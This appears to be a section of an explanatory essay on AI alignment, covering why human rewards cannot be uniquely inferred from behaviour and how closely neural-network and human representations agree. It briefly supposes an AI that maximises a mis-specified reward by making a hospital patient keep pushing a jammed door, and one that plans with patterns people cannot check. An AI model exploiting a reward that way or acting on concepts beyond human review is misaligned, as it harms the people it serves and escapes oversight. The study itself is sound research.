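Such assumptions don't have to list everything people value. The forum post *normative assumptions need not be complex* points out that a simple assumption can single out even a very complicated reward. For instance, the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want takes few bits to state and excludes the opposite of any reward they pursue with some success. It doesn't exclude the greedy pair, in which the patient always gets exactly what she wants. To exclude that pair, a designer might add the assumption that when people say they regret something, it was usually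 a mistake. The patient's remarks about quitting would then be evidence about her preferences rather than just more behaviour to explain. But this assumption gives the wrong answer if she is only saying what the nurses want to hear, and her behaviour can't show whether she is.

Examining how a person makes decisions might reveal which reward they have. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She could be judging by her cards, expecting to win and wanting the money, or judging by his confidence, expecting to lose and wanting to flatter him. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same call through different algorithms, so someone who could read her algorithm could tell which reward she had. This works only if the reader knows what the algorithm's symbols stand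 for, which is hard to determine for a computer program and much harder for a brain.

### Assuming the planner

The most demanding normative assumption specifies the whole planner. Economists and machine-learning researchers often assume that people choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. This excludes negated planners, but Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many rewards still fit. One is the logarithm of the probability of each action, which resembles the greedy pair's reward because it, too, simply restates the behaviour. More generally, for any function h of the situation, one can replace a reward r with

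r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next situation and β is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier. Behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that no amount of data from the same environment removes this ambiguity.

Suppose h is 10 in the hospital garden and 0 everywhere else, and β is 0.9. Walking to the garden earns the patient a bonus of 9. If she leaves at the next step, she loses 10, which is 9 after discounting. If she stays forever, she loses 1 at every step, which also adds up to 9 after discounting. The bonus therefore never changes what is best for her. But suppose the garden door jams. Pushing it still earns 9, and because she never reaches the garden, she never incurs the later loss. An AI that maximised this reward on her behalf might have her keep pushing the door.

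Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. This helps only when the planner is known, because the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. Another common remedy is to assume that the reward for one action in each situation is known, an assumption Rawat and Rust call "far from innocuous".

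Simplicity can't guarantee the right choice among the remaining rewards either. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if two rewards lead to the same behaviour but differ in a way that matters, no rule for choosing between them is right in both cases. Preferring short rewards could still be right more often than not, but only if people's actual rewards tend to be short in the chosen language.

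The assumed planner may also be wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the method then still yields a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the person's own. How much people discount the future is hard to observe, and Skalse and Abate show that, in the worst case, a tiny mistake about it can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) finds that if people discount hyperbolically, as many psychologists think we do, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough to identify the best policy.

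Imperfect assumptions can still be useful. Rawat and Rust report that researchers inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Treating drivers as roughly rational is reasonable for that purpose, and a bad route does limited harm.

Other researchers try to learn more about the planner. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what people believe an AI has done, so that approval based on a false belief doesn't count as approval of the real outcome. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable from its behaviour, so some assumptions about beliefs would have to come from sources other than behaviour.

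*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model to infer rewards from behaviour, using tasks where people's rewards are already known. A hospital could collect such examples from decisions where everyone agrees about what the patient wants. The AI would then have to generalise from these examples to patients like the smoker, whose wishes the staff disagree about.

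## How far human and AI representations agree

The 400-bit and 600-bit interpreters between the human language H and the AI's language M are made-up examples, and nobody has measured real ones. But researchers have compared trained networks' representations with each other and with people's, and the results give some idea of how large the mismatch is.

### Three ways to compare representations

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called its *representation* of that input. Two networks' lists can differ in length, and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. Most measures of agreement therefore compare the relations among one network's lists with the relations among the other's, using the same inputs for both.

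*Nearest-neighbour overlap* takes one input, say a patient's record, and finds the k records that each network places closest to it. If k is 10 and the networks agree on three of them, that record scores 0.3. The overall score is the average over all n records, and unrelated networks score about k/(n − 1). The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are or how the more distant records are arranged.

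*Kernel alignment* uses every pair of inputs. Let A_ij be the similarity of inputs i and j in one network and B_ij their similarity in the other, both adjusted so that the averages are zero. The score is

Σ A_ij B_ij / √( Σ A_ij² × Σ B_ij² )

which is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional. This measure ignores rotations and changes of scale. A few broad contrasts can also dominate it, so that two networks score well while disagreeing about most of the detail.

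A *linear mapping* is a table of weights that converts one network's numbers into another's. This comparison ignores any stretching that such a table can undo. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) warns that the test is also too easy to pass on small samples. With 1,000 records and 4,096 numbers for each, some linear mapping will usually fit any target exactly, even random numbers, so researchers have to test the mapping on new records. In *model stitching*, they feed the converted numbers into the second network's remaining layers and check whether that network still performs its task.

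### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different data and training goals are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and a good enough network would learn to model that world. If people's concepts also come from that world, an AI's ontology should become more like ours as the AI improves.

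Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models had higher neighbour overlap with vision models, but the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1. They leave open whether this is poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

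They give three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations suit many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occurred close together from observations picked independently. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to a and b becomes, up to a constant,

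log ( P(a | b) / P(a) )

For example, if drip stands appear in 1 per cent of all scenes but in 20 per cent of those near a hospital bed, the similarity between the two is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. This number depends only on the probabilities, as with natural latents, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on sentences would arrive at the same value. But the proof requires every photograph to correspond to exactly one sentence. Huh and colleagues admit that no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

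### What survived closer testing

Large networks can score as more similar simply because of their size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that wider networks have more similarity by chance, and that deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. If n inputs are paired at random, the expected kernel alignment is √(d₁d₂)/(n − 1), where d₁ and d₂ are the networks' effective numbers of dimensions. Two networks with 200 effective dimensions each would therefore score about 0.2 on 1,024 randomly paired inputs.

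Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and counting only the alignment that exceeded the shuffled scores. A language model's ability correlated with its kernel alignment to vision models at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

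*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbourhoods. It connects all the inputs in each network by the shortest possible tree and finds that more capable models also have more branches in common. The trend flattens when shared branches must also have similar lengths. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) finds that about 88 per cent of the shared branches join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees largely repeat the earlier test.

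Shi and colleagues also found that the shuffling correction can reverse a trend when applied to the best-matching layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and kernel alignment from 0.68 to −0.85. At fixed layers, the trend kept its sign. Whether distances converge therefore remains open.

Neighbour overlap can mislead in a small collection, because the nearest neighbours may not be very close. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 pictures and captions to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With few candidates, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is no better match. With millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same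 pose, and in the language model it is a caption about the same make.

Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the drop. Overlap between vision and language models also held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of it. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to the fact that ten neighbours cover shorter distances in a larger collection. That fits Koepke and colleagues' interpretation that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions brought them closer only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, those that did better on reasoning tests were no longer closer to vision models.

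### Shared features

Interpretability researchers ask more specifically whether separately trained networks contain the same individual features. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues suggested that they often do. They had found edge and curve detectors in several vision networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. Huh and colleagues cite later work on "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. But vision networks also contain neurons that each respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. We can't tell from a list of recognisable matches what share of all features match.

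Agreement also seems greatest near the input. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 language models. They divided each model at the first layer from which they could predict better than chance whether its answer would be right. Kernel alignment between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Outside mathematics, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on those that most got right.

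Usama and Chang also trained a detector to predict from one model's representations whether its answer would be correct, then applied it to another model. It was right 66 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 62.9 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the detector used changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. So models that share a feature don't necessarily rely on it.

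### Comparisons with people

In the largest comparisons with people, a person sees pictures of three objects and picks the odd one out. For a network, researchers find the two objects with the most similar representations and count the third as its choice. A public collection called THINGS contains 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time, and other people match it about two thirds of the time.

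*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices with those of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The researchers then broke each set down into about 70 dimensions. People's dimensions mostly concerned what an object is, while more of the network's concerned what it looks like. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but it was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. It only approximates "animal", much as "shows no signs of pain" only approximates "not in pain". In many cases the network made the same choice as people but relied on different dimensions.

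In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tested newer vision models on three kinds of comparison. They then fine-tuned the models to imitate human choices, using a teacher network they had fitted to the THINGS data.

| Objects to compare | Original models | After fine-tuning | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
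| From very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The fine-tuned models can beat the human figure because the researchers compared them with the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's. The original models did worst when the resemblance was abstract, such as in judging whether a lizard belongs with a fish or a plant. One placed lizards near plants and fruits of a similar colour or texture. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handles both images and text, did about as well as the better vision models. So the mismatch is large for some ordinary concepts, but training on human judgements can reduce it.

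Language models match people more closely in some areas. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to rate the similarity of colours, sounds and other sensations described in words, and recovered the human colour wheel from the ratings. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.75 between models and people on sarcasm and slang, lower than the correlations between people.

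*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* finds that people's similarity judgements about pictures and about descriptions share a structure, which resembles activity in high-level visual areas of the brain. Language models' representations predicted the judgements best. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if networks and brains are converging on the same reality, the factors that supposedly drive convergence, such as scale, should also bring networks closer to brains.

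Scale seems to matter less than the type of training, at least for agreement with human judgements. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues gave a similar three-object task to 77 language models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025). Models trained to follow instructions tended to agree better with people, while the number of parameters had little influence.

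Some of the disagreement may come from the measures. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity isn't a distance, because it depends on context and on which object comes first. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) takes up the point about context. Measures can also overstate agreement. A flexible mapping from a network to human choices can fit well even if the network works quite differently from a person, and *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that the best-fitting model may not be the right one.

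### Real structure or shared training?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to. The rival explanation is that the networks agree because their makers use much the same data, architectures and training methods. Most of the data are photographs people chose to take and text people chose to write. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) therefore suggests, more modestly, that networks may converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

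Usama and Chang found that networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a kernel alignment of 0.864 compared with 0.612. These are raw scores on a few hundred problems, so chance similarity may have inflated them. Even so, a high score doesn't show that two networks have learned the same thing about the world. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence from fine-tuning. Their vision models became more alike after they all learned from the same teacher.

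Shi and colleagues prove for two simple kinds of network that training choices can determine whether distances agree. In the first, separate training runs produce different distances however much data they get, unless the designer adds a standard penalty on large weights. In the second, two training goals produce distances that have the same order but different sizes. Several of the theory's predictions failed in more realistic networks, so it shows only that these outcomes are possible, not that they are usual.

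Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the data while keeping the world the same. One network might learn about a hospital from the staff's notes, and another, with a different architecture, from unlabelled readings from heat, vibration and air-quality sensors. Finding that both networks grouped patients in the same way in fine detail would be good evidence of real structure. If agreement declined as the data had less in common, shared training would be the better explanation, provided that both sources contained the relevant information. The reverse experiment would use one training method in several simulated worlds with different structures, so any agreement that remained would have to come from the method.

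The comparisons between vision and language are a weak version of the first experiment. They are some evidence that broad categories reflect real structure, but the agreement could also arise because people chose both the pictures and the captions.

### What networks find simple

A trained network's preference for simple solutions is the nearest thing it has to a description language. Even a single artificial neuron has such a preference. Suppose a neuron takes two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. We use 1 for "yes" and draw w₁, w₂ and b at random from the same bell curve centred on zero. The table shows how often the neuron computes each of three functions, depending on which number we use for "no".

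| Function | "No" is 0 | "No" is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| Copy the first answer | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Yes if exactly one answer is yes | 0% | 0% |

With the first encoding, "always yes" is almost six times as probable as copying, as if its description were 2.5 bits shorter. With the second, the two functions are equally probable. The network has too few neurons to compute the last function in either encoding.

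Larger networks also favour simple functions. Huh and colleagues cite work by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and others, who gave random weights to networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2^128 possible functions of these inputs, but the networks mostly computed ones whose tables of outputs compress well. Damien Teney and colleagues later showed that networks built from the most common type of neuron favour simple functions, while networks built from some other types favour complicated ones, especially if the weights are large.

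This preference also differs from a preference for short programs. A very short program can check whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, but this is hard for ordinary networks to learn because changing any one answer changes the result. Suppose we change the inputs so that the i-th one shows whether an odd number of the first i answers were "yes". A short program converts either version into the other, so K hardly changes, but the network now only has to copy its last input, which is easy. The invariance theorem has no counterpart for how easily a network learns something.

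### Average agreement and safety margins

A translation constant must cover every object, whereas a similarity score is an average over the inputs tested. If two networks represent a million patients identically except for a hundred in a rare emergency, their neighbour overlap would normally be above 0.999, yet they could disagree completely about those hundred. Two representations can match on one distribution of inputs and differ on another, and an AI that searches for high-scoring plans may favour the cases where they differ.

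Similarity scores also can't be converted into bits. A linear mapping between two networks resembles an interpreter, but its length doesn't give even an upper bound on the translation constant, because the mapping is only approximately right, and only for inputs like those in the test. Without compression, the mapping is also far longer than the 1,000-bit safety margin for rankings in the earlier example. If each network represents an input with 4,096 numbers, the mapping has about 16.8 million weights, which take some 134 million bits at 8 bits each, though compression might shorten it a great deal.

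Finally, comparisons with humans can cover only concepts that people have. The odd-one-out tests use pictures of familiar things, such as lions and banjos. If an AI has learned to recognise a pattern in brain scans that no doctor has noticed, there are no human judgements to compare it with. The AI's score on these tests would be the same whether the pattern was harmless or the AI was using it to plan its next actions.
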